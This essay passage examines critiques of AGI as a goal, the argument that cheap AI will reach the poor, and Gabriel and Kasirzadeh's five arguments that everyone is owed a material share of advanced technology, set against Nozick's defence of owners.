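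Even if all of this history is right, it doesn't settle whether AGI is a good goal. Francis Galton, who founded eugenics, also developed the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody proposes giving that up. Vilaça (2026), in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, makes a similar complaint about a later article by Torres. He argues that calling a view eugenic discredits it without explaining what is wrong with it. Vilaça has a stake in the dispute, because Torres had linked a paper Vilaça co-wrote to "digital eugenics".

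People grouped under the TESCREAL label also disagree more than the acronym suggests, including about whether to build AGI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders would find strange, but objects to treating everyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding them all. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the rationalist community, wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, yet both count as TESCREAList. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence, and he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which critics place in the same circles.

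Origins can still be a reason for suspicion. If a movement began by ranking people, it makes sense to check whether its products still do, but the evidence has to come from the products themselves. A fair distribution of AGI's gains would largely defeat this argument, which depends on the prediction that AGI will serve some kinds of people and exclude others. If poor, disabled and Black people received their full share, the remaining objection would mostly be to the goal's origins.

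### Who chose the goal

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) examine the choices people make in defining AGI. They argue that intelligence is a *thick* concept, meaning that, like "health", it both describes something and approves of it. Any definition therefore contains a judgement about which abilities matter.

Some of these judgements are easy to see once someone points them out. OpenAI's definition counts economically valuable work, which leaves out unpaid work such as looking after a parent at home. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed testing whether an AI could turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an average American home to make coffee, which requires physical skills that many other definitions omit. Most definitions compare the machine with one person rather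 than a group working together. Many also treat intelligence as skill in reaching whatever goal one has, so an AI doesn't count as more intelligent for noticing that its goal is bad.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues don't think anyone could define AGI without such choices. They object that experts present these choices as technical matters, and that the people most likely to suffer from AI have hardly any part in making them. They argue that publishing the reasons for the choices wouldn't be enough. They compare the problem to that of the UN's climate panel, where developed countries supplied 89 per cent of the government reviews of a summary for policymakers. Outsiders can read such documents and still lack the expertise to work out an alternative that suits them better.

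*Unsocial Intelligence* leaves open whether people should rework the idea of AGI or discard it. In a later paper, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues ask researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They think the shared term hides deep disagreement, and that money and luck can make a goal popular without anyone showing that it is worthwhile. They cite reports that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to count AGI as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits, a test that does not measure whether humanity benefits. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) also treats AGI as a contested area of research, not a milestone that the winning company can declare.

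Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit they can't rule out that the goal of AGI only needs a better definition. They still expect the term to attract hype however carefully researchers define it, and they think a single unifying goal crowds out other worthwhile goals. But their own comparison with health weakens their case. People disagree about what health is, and doctors have often defined it badly for women and disabled people, yet few conclude that medicine should stop pursuing it. The values in a goal are a reason to let more people argue about it, and a reason to drop it only if those values are bad or that argument never happens.

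This objection would still apply if the benefits were distributed fairly. People could receive generous payments from a technology yet have had no say in its design or purposes. They could be dominated much like the people who live on an AI company's monthly payment.

### What talk of AGI displaces

The AI Now Institute, an American research group, argued in 2025 that AGI had become "the argument to end all other arguments". Because AGI could supposedly solve any problem, its backers can justify almost any harm caused by building it. AI Now cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed the climate harm from data centres, saying that people are bad at coordinating and AGI has a better chance of solving climate change. This treats a lack of political will as a lack of intelligence. AI Now also thinks the promise of AGI keeps investment flowing to the few companies that already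 control data and computing power, and takes authority away from people such as nurses, who know what a hospital needs.

AI companies' own writing can make the pursuit of AGI seem unavoidable. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses a 2024 essay in which Altman tells the history of AI as thousands of years of discovery, ending when people learned to "melt sand" and turn it into computer chips. This account makes decisions by particular firms and investors look like the natural course of history, which nobody chose and nobody can reasonably oppose.

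In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountable AI. They criticise both people who fear AGI and people who welcome it, and much of their case concerns how the value of reducing extinction risk is calculated. Suppose extinction would prevent 10 trillion future lives. An action that lowers its probability by one in a million then counts as saving 10 million lives, and hardly any programme for people alive now can compete. But the one-in-a-million figure is a personal judgement, not an observed frequency. The method also favours dangers that are simple to model. Rights violations could weaken democracy, which could then lead to a failure to cooperate against disaster. Müller and Spielkamp think this route to collapse is about as plausible as an AI that escapes control, but it gets far less attention.

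In her Delft talk *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) accuses longtermist philosophers of giving AI companies a moral excuse. She traces longtermism, usually seen as a late offshoot of effective altruism at Oxford, further back to transhumanist email lists of the 1990s and to Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste", which made reducing risks to humanity's expansion into space the top moral priority. Technology billionaires then praised this work and funded institutes that produce more of it. If a future full of digital people matters more than anything happening today, companies can present building AGI as a kind of philanthropy and treat low pay, pollution and biased systems as minor harms.

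Crary also argues that adding up wellbeing is a poor way to see structural injustice. A total would reflect the hardship of Sandy, the tenant in Young's example, but it would not show how deposits, rents and bus routes, which a reformer would need to change, combined to cause it.

Brennan defends longtermists on several of these points. Climate policy also requires sacrifices for people who aren't born yet, and the large effective altruist funders support charities for people alive now as well as work on the far future. Brennan thinks the real dispute is over the factual question of whether AI could cause extinction within decades. Crary's criticism also doesn't apply to every hope for AGI, because someone can reject longtermism entirely and still want AGI in the hope that it will cure malaria within twenty years.

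In *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2025) defends studying powerful AI before it arrives. He rejects the claim that worrying about future systems must take attention from present harms. Müller and Spielkamp don't settle the empirical question of whether one cause takes support from another or adds to it. They report that the funder Open Philanthropy gave $336 million to research on making AI follow human aims, but they don't report that accountability work would otherwise have received the money.

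Lazar avoids grand predictions and asks what hazards a plausible extension of today's systems would create in today's institutions. For instance, AI agents released into an economy of dominant platforms would tend to concentrate power further. He credits early warnings about biased algorithms with keeping the harm smaller than many had feared. This reasoning supports studying AGI, not building it. Lazar writes that a company aiming at superintelligence without considering how the public could control it is putting democratic freedoms at risk.

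Sharing the gains from AGI fairly would partly address the complaint about diverted attention, since the money could pay for neglected work later. But it wouldn't help people who died waiting or answer Crary's moral point that large total benefits in the future don't excuse harming somebody now.

### Is AGI only a myth?

Several of these critics also doubt that AGI is coming. AI Now cites a survey from early 2025 in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In April 2026 Crary saw little reason to expect language models to become agents, because agency involves stepping back from an impulse and asking whether one should act on it.

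These doubts are much weaker now that companies sell AI agents. These agents may not reflect on their reasons in Crary's sense, but an employer deciding whether to replace an accountant doesn't need them to. The surveyed researchers could still be right to doubt that scaling alone is enough, since developers have also changed their methods. Lazar points to models that use more computation on harder problems and can revisit their reasoning, which substantially eases two limits that could plausibly have seemed inherent to language models.

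Progress of this kind weakens only those criticisms that depend on AGI being impossible. It makes the others more urgent, because a system that can act across a whole economy is harder to test than a chatbot and gives its owner more power. *The Myth of AGI*, co-written by Alex Hanna of Gebru's research institute, advises readers to ask what social or political problems anyone promoting AGI is trying to paper over, which remains a fair question even if the technology works.

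### What these critics would build instead

Gebru and Torres want researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety procedures. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would spread computing resources over many specific goals and involve more communities in choosing them. If the field must have one overarching aim, they propose supporting and benefiting human beings, which is close to OpenAI's promise but leaves out AGI. Müller and Spielkamp favour assessing AI's effects on basic rights and studying it where people use it. Before regional elections in Germany, AlgorithmWatch found that chatbots' safeguards against misinformation didn't reliably recognise or protect regional candidates. Crary proposes the political remedies of keeping private money out of journalism, politics and education, and protecting the parts of universities that study society historically.

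Giving up AGI could also mean giving up gains for the poor. Brennan makes this objection to Torres, who has elsewhere called for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, and points out that for most of history only half of all children lived to 15, while now 96 per cent do. This counts against a general halt, but *The TESCREAL Bundle* would allow specialised tools such as a tumour detector or a crop-disease app. It is harder to say how much poor people would lose without a general system. Somebody has to pay for each specialised tool, and developers tend to build for customers with money, much as research funding favours cystic fibrosis over sickle cell anaemia. A general system can help with problems that no company would make a product for, though it may be least reliable on them because nobody will have tested it there.

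Some engineers prefer specialised systems for reasons unrelated to justice. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that people aren't truly general, so matching them is too narrow an aim for the field. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) proposes many specialised modules working together, as a more sustainable route to the practical benefits people expect from AGI. But if the modules worked together well enough, they would cover nearly the same range of tasks as AGI. If people could combine medical, legal and financial modules for any purpose, the combined system would, like AGI, have no defined use to test, and whoever controlled it would hold much the same power as the owner of an AGI.

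## The case that cheap AI will reach almost everyone

Some people expect AI to benefit the poor even if nobody reforms society first. They think it will spread as mobile phones did, because it will be cheap and people will want it. AI companies and developing countries both hope for this. According to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026), developing countries hope AI will let them skip entire stages of technological development.

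### Why the gains might spread without a plan

A million people can use the same AI model without using it up. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but serving another user costs the developer only a little for chip time and electricity. Even customers with very little money are therefore worth serving, provided they cover that small cost.

The price of a given level of ability also falls quickly. Stanford University's AI Index tracked what developers charged for models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test of knowledge. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the price of a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, dropped from $20 to 7 cents. For a woman living on $3 a day, ten chatbot exchanges of a thousand words each would cost 27 cents at the 2022 price, nearly a tenth of a day's income, and about a tenth of a cent at the 2024 price.

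Optimists expect competition to stop companies from holding prices high and keeping the savings as profit. They expect this especially from open-weight models, which anyone with suitable chips can run, adapt to a local language or sell access to. A company with a closed model can't charge much more than these sellers unless its model is clearly better. The Japan Times' *Who gains in an AI-supercharged economy?* (2026) similarly predicts that the biggest rewards will shift from the builders of AI to its users.

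Cheap expertise should help most where experts are scarce. A patient in Zurich who asks an AI system about a rash could also see a dermatologist. For a nurse in a village clinic a day's journey from the nearest dermatologist, the system's answer is the only specialist opinion available, so an equally good answer helps her patient more.

People can also benefit from AI without using it. If AI helps researchers develop a malaria vaccine, a child can benefit from the vaccine without having a phone. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes aid agencies' interest in remote-controlled trucks that carry supplies into dangerous areas, and in mobile phone data that can show when large numbers of people are fleeing.

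### How little inventors have kept

Some historical evidence supports the idea that inventors can't keep most of the value they create. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make shoes keeps the saving as extra profit if its price stays the same, but if rivals copy the method and the price falls, the saving goes to people who buy shoes. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, the economist William Nordhaus (2005) derived equations for these extra profits and then estimated their size for American businesses outside farming since the Second World War.

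He concluded that innovators had kept about 2.2 per cent of the total gain. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* explains that this figure combines two estimates: innovators captured about 7 per cent of the gain at first, and their share then shrank by around a fifth each year as others caught up. Suppose an invention is worth $100 million a year to society. Its inventor makes $7 million in the first year, $5.6 million in the second and $4.5 million in the third. After ten years the inventor has made about $31 million out of a total gain of $1 billion, and will make less than $4 million more.

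High share prices for AI companies are weak evidence that those companies will keep most of what AI is worth, because investors can be badly wrong about how much firms will keep. Between 1995 and 2000, the market value of American "new economy" firms rose by about $6 trillion. Nordhaus calculated that this rise would make sense if the firms could keep 90 per cent of the gains from a productivity boom, about forty times the share innovators had kept in the past.

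But the estimate doesn't show that the other 98 per cent went to the poor. People who buy more of something gain more when its price falls, and someone with no money for shoes gains nothing from cheaper ones. The estimate is also an average over half a century of American innovation, much of which rivals could copy. It would be a poor guide to AI if a few companies controlled something that rivals couldn't copy, such as most of the world's chips. And if AI added $20 trillion a year to world output, 2.2 per cent of that would still be $440 billion a year, enough to buy considerable political influence.

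### What Amodei expects for poor countries

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* contains one of the most detailed optimistic forecasts. He runs Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in people believing it, though he is franker than many optimists about what could go wrong.

He expects "powerful AI", his term for something close to AGI, to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Doctors could then prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases and eliminate most cancer. He thinks maybe half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within five to ten years of powerful AI. He suggests aiming for developing countries to be healthier by then than rich countries are today.

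Some of Amodei's reasons concern how easy new treatments would be to deliver. Malaria is hard to eradicate partly because patients need treatment each time they catch it. A one-time vaccine would simplify the work, and releasing altered mosquitoes might end the disease without treating millions of people individually. A global campaign has already eliminated smallpox, and Amodei thinks AI could plan such campaigns better than people do.

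He is less confident about incomes. When he wrote, output per person was about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20 per cent a year in developing countries, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current level in five to ten years, but it would take nearly ten, because at that rate $2,000 becomes about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten. The East Asian economies he offers as a precedent grew about half as fast.

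Amodei himself raises many of the obvious objections. Corruption and weak institutions can make a good plan fail, people may refuse treatments they distrust, and automation may make it harder for poor countries to industrialise. He writes that his growth scenario is "not what happens by default". He would consider it "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest.

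In 2026 he has put more emphasis on distribution. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that technology and markets would deliver the fundamental benefits "almost faster than we can take them", but that spreading wealth and political freedom would be hard. Patel pointed out that poor countries have usually caught up by combining foreign capital with their own underused labour, and that this may stop working once AI can do the work. Amodei suggested building data centres in Africa and starting AI-driven drug companies in developing countries, with some help from philanthropy. Data centres need few staff once running, so the local benefit would depend largely on who owned them and how much tax they paid.

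In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei warned that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He also wrote that American or European approval typically takes a drug seven to eight years, and that AI will overload the approval system unless it is reformed. If he is right, few new drugs could reach the poorest countries within five years, so the lower end of his 2024 forecast looks doubtful.

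Amodei and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, according to NDTV's *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*. He credits the Gates Foundation and PEPFAR, the American government's HIV programme, with saving tens of millions of lives in developing countries. Donors and taxpayers paid for that work, so it is better evidence that organised giving works than that cheap technology spreads by itself.

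### Help for people who can't pay

Companies have little reason to serve refugees who have no money. David Miliband heads the International Rescue Committee (IRC), an aid organisation that works in war zones and disaster areas. In *Who Will Benefit From the AI Revolution?* (2026), he argues that the technology "delivering fortunes in Silicon Valley" can also deliver help to the least fortunate. He claims only that AI *can* do this, so he could be right even if it never happens because nobody pays for it.

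The International Rescue Committee's own projects give some idea of what such help requires. According to its *How the IRC is using AI to reach more people in crisis*, humanitarian crises affect nearly 240 million people while aid is falling, and the IRC is using AI in 20 projects to reach more of them, faster. One project builds on Signpost, a digital service that tells people in a crisis where to find shelter, food or medical care. Cisco, which helps fund Signpost, reports in *Connecting People to Humanitarian Assistance With Responsible AI* (2026) that the service has helped 20 million people. That figure covers the whole service, not the AI chat tool that the IRC is now adding to help caseworkers keep up with enquiries. The tool depends on much besides AI, including verified local information, offline maps, support in 12 languages and a decade of donations.

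Annan (2026), in *I’m a humanitarian leader who’s all in on AI. Here’s why*, thinks aid organisations should be among AI's strongest advocates, but only with evidence, oversight and strict safeguards. Kapila (2026), in *Should we trust AI with humanitarian aid?*, describes two refugees whose cases show why the safeguards matter, since automation reached both but helped only one. In a Rohingya camp in Bangladesh, Razia lost her place on the food register by mistake. A chatbot investigated and passed the problem to a human official, and she was back on the register within a day. Azmat, who is elderly, couldn't update the biometric record that the welfare system required. The system cut off Azmat's aid, and there was no human to appeal to.

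### Where the argument could fail

Cheap AI doesn't make electricity, phones or internet connections cheap. For someone on $3 a day, a $60 phone costs twenty days' income whether the chatbot costs 27 cents a day or nothing. Neighbours can share a phone, and a nurse can ask a chatbot on a patient's behalf, so AI can also help people who don't own a device. Language is another barrier. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) finds that AI use broadens more slowly in countries where English isn't an official language.

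Asking a model a question doesn't use it up, but every answer takes time on a chip. In *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, Dwarkesh Patel discusses a forecast that those two companies will soon control most usable computing power, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. If chips are scarce, a company will earn more by answering a bank than by answering a farmer on a free account, and it may give the farmer a weaker model or a daily limit. Open-weight models only partly solve this, since somebody still has to supply the chips. Small models that run on a phone avoid the problem, but they are less capable.

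The falling prices are also for older levels of ability, and how much that matters depends on the task. A farmer who wants to know why her maize is turning yellow needs a correct answer, even if a bank has a better model. But if she is disputing the boundary of her field with a mining company, an AI lawyer that was excellent two years ago may lose to the company's new one. Amodei seems to have this problem in mind when he proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action by a government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's, though he doesn't propose the same right for disputes with companies.

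Market power could stop the savings from reaching users. Fortune (2026) quotes Amodei as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power is concentrating in a few AI companies, "almost overnight, almost by accident". Open-weight models limit what these companies can charge only while somebody keeps releasing good ones, and governments could restrict access to them. Even if AI companies compete fiercely, the users who gain may be other businesses, which may not pass the savings on. A bank that assesses loans for a tenth of the old cost might lower its interest rates, but it has little reason to if it is the only lender in town.

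The most serious difficulty is that poor people lack many things that intelligence alone can't provide. The nurse may learn exactly what her patient has and still not have the drug to treat it. A farmer who knows when to plant and what to spray still needs seed, water and a road to the market. As good advice becomes abundant, these scarcer things may hold people back more, and their owners may be able to charge more for them. If AI raises harvests by a fifth across a district where most farmers rent their fields, the landlords can raise the rent. More capable AI could eventually make some of these things cheaper by designing better seeds or building materials, but it can't create more land near a town.

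### Gaining something and gaining enough

If prices keep falling, most people will quite likely gain something from AI, through a phone, a nurse or a vaccine. That doesn't mean everyone will. Azmat lost food aid to an automated system, and cheaper chatbots would not have restored it. Someone who gets free medical advice but loses her job to the same technology may also be worse off overall.

People can benefit from cheap AI without gaining *enough*. Suppose a farmer on $3 a day owns her field, follows an AI system's advice and earns a fifth more. She now has $3.60 a day, which may mean better food and school books for her children. She has benefited materially without any redistribution, but she still couldn't afford an operation or a secondary school with fees, even if AI were free. Cheap AI gives people things that are easy to copy, such as advice, while surgery, teachers and land cost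 about as much as before.

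## The case that everyone is owed a share

Suppose cheap AI raises a farmer's income from $3 to $3.60 a day. On the optimists' account, this is good luck, and nobody would have wronged her if it had never happened. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think she has a right to benefit. Their *Central Claim*, which covers advanced technologies in general, is that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use".

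"Everyone" includes people who did nothing to build the technology. The farmer's benefit must be material, not just an opportunity, but it could come as a phone app, a clinic or money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think people probably also have a right to a say in how the technology is governed, but that is a separate claim, and they don't argue for it. A technology counts as "advanced" if it profoundly affects many parts of life and could create enormous value, depending on how people distribute and use it. If AI turned out to be less important, the claim that everyone is owed a share might not cover it.

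Both philosophers work at Google DeepMind, though they write in their own names. Their conclusion is hardly self-serving, since their employer would presumably have to provide part of what people can claim. But they don't say how large anyone's share should be, and a company can easily accept an obligation of unspecified size.

### The forceps and the seat belt

In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps for difficult births. The alternatives were a caesarean, which often killed the mother, or breaking her pubic bone. To protect its business, the family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, carrying it in closed bags and using it under surgical drapes. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device that he had invented independently, and within a decade forceps were part of standard practice.

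Volvo did the opposite in 1959, when its engineer Nils Bohlin invented the three-point seat belt. The company filed an open patent, which let other manufacturers use the design for free. The belt halved the rate of injury in accidents, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that it has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The two cases show how much can depend on an inventor's decision to share. But Volvo made its money from cars and could give away one part, whereas an AI company that gave away its models would be giving away its main product. Patents offer a middle course between keeping an invention secret and giving it away. A modern patent typically lasts about twenty years and requires the inventor to publish the design. Under such a rule, the Chamberlens could have profited from the forceps for about two decades, and every surgeon in Europe could still have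 had them most of a century before Palfijn.

### Human rights and essential goods

The argument from human rights starts from the idea that everyone has a right to what a minimally decent life requires, such as food, shelter, health care and education. Many people lack these things, and if a technology is necessary to provide them, those people have a claim to it. Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) similarly gives everyone the right "to share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Latin American delegates championed this provision because they thought economic development depended on access to science.

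The word "necessary" limits the argument. A vaccine may be the only way to prevent mass deaths during an epidemic, but AI is rarely the only way to meet a need. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh admit this, and suggest that a technology need only be the best feasible way. Mobile phones, for example, have brought market prices, lessons and health advice to people in poor countries without the conditions that donors attach to aid. They add that people gain rights to more things as more becomes possible. Nobody in 1900 could have had a right to antibiotics, and AI may likewise raise the standard of health care that people can reasonably demand.

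Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that when governments fail to uphold human rights, the duty can pass to whoever is able to help, which may include the people who control a powerful technology. This is their reply to the objection that human rights bind governments, not inventors.

They also accept that the argument supports only a limited claim. If the farmer's income reached a comfortable level and her children were healthy and at school, she would have no further claim on this basis, however rich AI made other people. The Central Claim has no such limit, so it needs other support.

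### Great good at small cost

The argument from beneficence, or doing good, can start from *act consequentialism*, the theory that everyone must always do whatever has the best overall results. On this theory, keeping a hugely valuable technology from others would almost always be wrong. But many people find the theory too demanding, and object that it allows serious harm to a few people if that increases the total good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh therefore rely instead on a weaker principle, that people who can do something extraordinarily good with little sacrifice ought to do it. This principle covers any benefit AI could bring to people, whether they are poor or comfortable.

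Critics can object that advanced AI is expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost should be judged relative to the good the AI does, so even a very large cost can be minor. But if "little cost" means "little compared with the benefit", the weak principle is nearly as demanding as the theory it replaced. Suppose surgeons could save a hundred people's legs by using tissue from one healthy man's leg, which he would lose. His loss is a hundredth of the gain, so it would count as little on this reading, but hardly anyone would call it minor or blame him for refusing.

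Once a model has been built, letting another million people use it is relatively cheap. But investors who expected to give everything away would never have paid to build it, so the remaining cost of sharing is small only after they have received some return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also think well-designed institutions could secure returns for inventors and spread the benefits widely.

A duty to do good also doesn't necessarily give any particular person a claim to help. A rich woman who gives generously to one famine charity has arguably done her duty, and she hasn't wronged the people whom another charity would have fed. Similarly, the duty to do good may show that the Chamberlens behaved badly, but not that each woman who died in childbirth had a right to their forceps.

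### The lottery of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before age five than one born in a high-income country. According to *luck egalitarianism*, it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and luckier people have a responsibility to do something about it. Since access to major technologies strongly affects people's life chances, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think this responsibility extends to how people distribute AI and its benefits.

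This argument doesn't depend on proving what made poor countries poor. It also still applies after people have met their basic needs, because two comfortable people can still have very unequal prospects.

One objection is that fairness is a reason to give people money, not technology in particular. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that technology is an unusually powerful way to change people's opportunities, and that rich countries aren't making the transfers that could achieve the same thing. Another objection is that bad luck that is nobody's fault doesn't create a duty for anyone. They defend the fairness argument by pointing out that most people take fairness seriously in ordinary life, but they also turn to other arguments about how the world economy works. Someone who has no sense that birthplace is unfair will find little here to change their mind.

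The argument also does not show that everyone is owed a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe it as global because people needn't be very badly off to have a claim, but it gives no claim to those born into the best circumstances. And unfairness alone is not a reason to share a technology rather than destroy it. If the Chamberlens had melted down their forceps, their patients would no longer have had an unfair advantage over other women. Explaining why that would have been a terrible idea requires the argument about doing good.

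### The shared tree of knowledge

AI depends on work that its developers didn't do. It runs on systems of logic that mathematicians such as Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago, and its developers learned their trade from teachers and textbooks. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this inheritance the global tree of knowledge and base two arguments on it.

One argument concerns the people who built up knowledge in the past. Science is a shared practice whose purpose Francis Bacon described in 1605 as "the relief of man's estate", and those who draw on its shared knowledge should add to it. They usually do this by publishing research, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that for AI this will often be too little, and sometimes too dangerous, since the same knowledge could help people do harm. Developers could give back in other ways, such as investing their profits in the health and education of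 the people who will carry on scientific work.

The other argument is that everyone who helps with a joint effort should get something back from it. Contributors alive now include the miners who dig up rare earths, the teachers who train engineers, the people who run transport systems and the taxpayers who fund universities. Critics can reply that these people already get paid, but Gabriel and Kasirzadeh doubt that the pay is fair. Their doubt is plausible for Kenyan data workers earning half the national average, but less so for a well-paid Swiss railway engineer.

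It is also doubtful that everyone contributes to AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the examples of young children, fishers and the inhabitants of remote islands. Their practical answer is that nobody can trace every contribution to something as large as modern AI, so the safest way to pay all the contributors is to include everyone. This is a sensible rule for a fund, but it doesn't show that an islander who contributed nothing has a claim to a share, only that she would be hard to identify.

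A deeper answer is that the natural resources used to build AI belong to everyone. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth in its uncultivated state was common property, and some philosophers, such as Hillel Steiner, now defend a global trust for natural resources. Catholic social teaching similarly holds that the earth's goods are meant for all, a principle Pope Leo XIV affirms in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), his encyclical on protecting the human person in the age of AI. In the Catholic tradition, this principle allows private property but limits what owners may do with it. If so, the islander has a claim because she is human, regardless of what she contributed.

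The size of her share depends on what counts as a common good. The metals, fuel and water that go into AI are only a small part of its value. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) cites an estimate that raw materials and unimproved land account for at most 5 per cent of American national income. If accumulated knowledge is also a common good, her share could be much larger, but her claim would then rest mostly on inherited ideas.

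### The rules of the world economy

The last argument starts from the political philosopher John Rawls's view that principles of justice apply to a society's main institutions because people cooperate through them, can't easily escape them and must obey them under threat of force. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now has the same features. People in different countries make things for one another under trade and investment rules that governments enforce with sanctions. These rules strongly affect the lives of people who never agreed to them.

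Philosophers disagree about how strict the global principles should be. Charles Beitz and Simon Caney would apply the same demanding standards across the world as within a country, while David Miller and others defend weaker ones. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think the present system fails even the weaker standards. Hunger affects 650 million people, and 150 million children have stunted growth. The system's rules contribute to this, for example by letting whoever controls a country sell its natural resources, whether or not its people benefit. Technology companies profit from the same system and can help, so they share a responsibility to make up for its injustice.

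Someone could accept all of this and conclude that governments should change the trade rules, since it isn't obvious why a distorted tariff should give anyone a share in AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that those who could change the rules mostly aren't doing so, and that technology can improve people's lives in the meantime. The claim to a share in AI is therefore partly a substitute for other remedies, and it would weaken if governments began to provide them.

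| Argument | Who gets a claim from it | Does it stop once people meet their basic needs? | Main objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | People who lack essentials | Yes | Rights bind governments, not inventors | The duty passes to those able to help |
| Beneficence | Everyone, if a duty to do good creates claims at all | No | Building AI is very expensive | The cost is small compared with the good it does |
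| Lottery of birth | People with worse prospects through bad luck | No | Bad luck alone creates no duties | Most people do treat such unfairness as a reason to act |
| Tree of knowledge | Contributors, or everyone if the earth is common property | No | Contributors already get paid, and some people contribute nothing | Pay is often unfair, and nobody can trace every contribution |
| World economy | People living under unjust global rules | Only if justice requires no more than a minimum | Strong duties of justice stop at the border | Even weak global standards condemn the present rules |

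All five arguments support the claim to a share of the farmer on $3 a day. The arguments about human rights and the lottery of birth don't support the claim of a well-off person in Denmark, and the one about the world economy supports it only weakly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that no single argument settles the matter and rely on the five together. Combined, the arguments make a much stronger case for the poor than for the well-off, whose claim depends mainly on the tree of knowledge argument.

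### Nozick's case for the owner

Nozick gives the best-known defence of the opposite view. He argues that someone who makes a thing owns it, provided they bought or contracted for everything that went into it. There is no further question about how society should divide it, because things come into the world already owned.

Robert Nozick asks readers to imagine that everyone starts with whatever share of wealth they think is fair. A million people then each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball star Wilt Chamberlain, who ends the season $250,000 richer. The new distribution is unequal, but everyone who paid was free to spend the money on something else, and everyone who stayed at home still has the share they started with. To preserve the original distribution, somebody would have to keep stopping people from spending their money as they like, or keep taking it back afterwards. An AI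 company with hundreds of millions of willing customers could defend its profits the same way.

Nozick also denies that people owe anything in return for benefits they never asked for. Suppose a neighbourhood sets up a public address system, and each of its 365 adults is assigned one day a year to play records and tell stories over it. You have sometimes opened your window to listen. Nozick thinks you still don't have to take your turn if you would rather have had neither the entertainment nor the work. He compares such demands to throwing a book into someone's house and then grabbing money for it. He extends the argument to culture as a whole, denying that people who have benefited from the work of countless forgotten others carry a "general floating debt" for society to collect.

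This objection directly challenges the tree of knowledge argument. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies are not like someone listening at a window. They gather public knowledge on an industrial scale to train products that they sell, so they are more like a neighbour who records the broadcasts and sells copies. This makes it much more plausible that the companies owe something, but it doesn't explain why they owe it to everybody. Boole died long ago without asking for payment, and a farmer alive today needs some reason to count as one of his heirs. The best reason is that science is still a joint effort which living people support, but then the farmer's claim depends on the disputed idea that nearly everyone contributes.

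Nozick's theory may protect AI companies less than it first appears to. It protects only makers who have bought or contracted for what they used. If a company trained its model on writing that belonged to other people without their agreement, its title to the model is open to challenge under the theory. But only the writers would have a complaint, so a farmer who has never published anything would get nothing from it.

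He sets one other limit on ownership. Nobody may take something previously unowned if that leaves others worse off because they can no longer use it. The owner of the only water hole in a desert can't charge whatever he likes. But a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals may set his own terms for selling it, since other people can still get the chemicals and are no worse off than if he had never made the drug. By this reasoning, the Chamberlens also took nothing from anyone, since Palfijn was free to invent forceps himself and eventually did.

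The forceps case therefore shows where the two views differ. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh see hiding a device that could have saved so many women as a plain example of what goes wrong when inventors think only of themselves. On Nozick's theory, hiding it violated nobody's rights, though he could still have called it cruel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that in his later work he recognised several layers of ethics, of which society may enforce only the most basic, respect for people's negative rights. On that view, the Chamberlens might have had a moral duty to share, but nobody would have been entitled to force them to.

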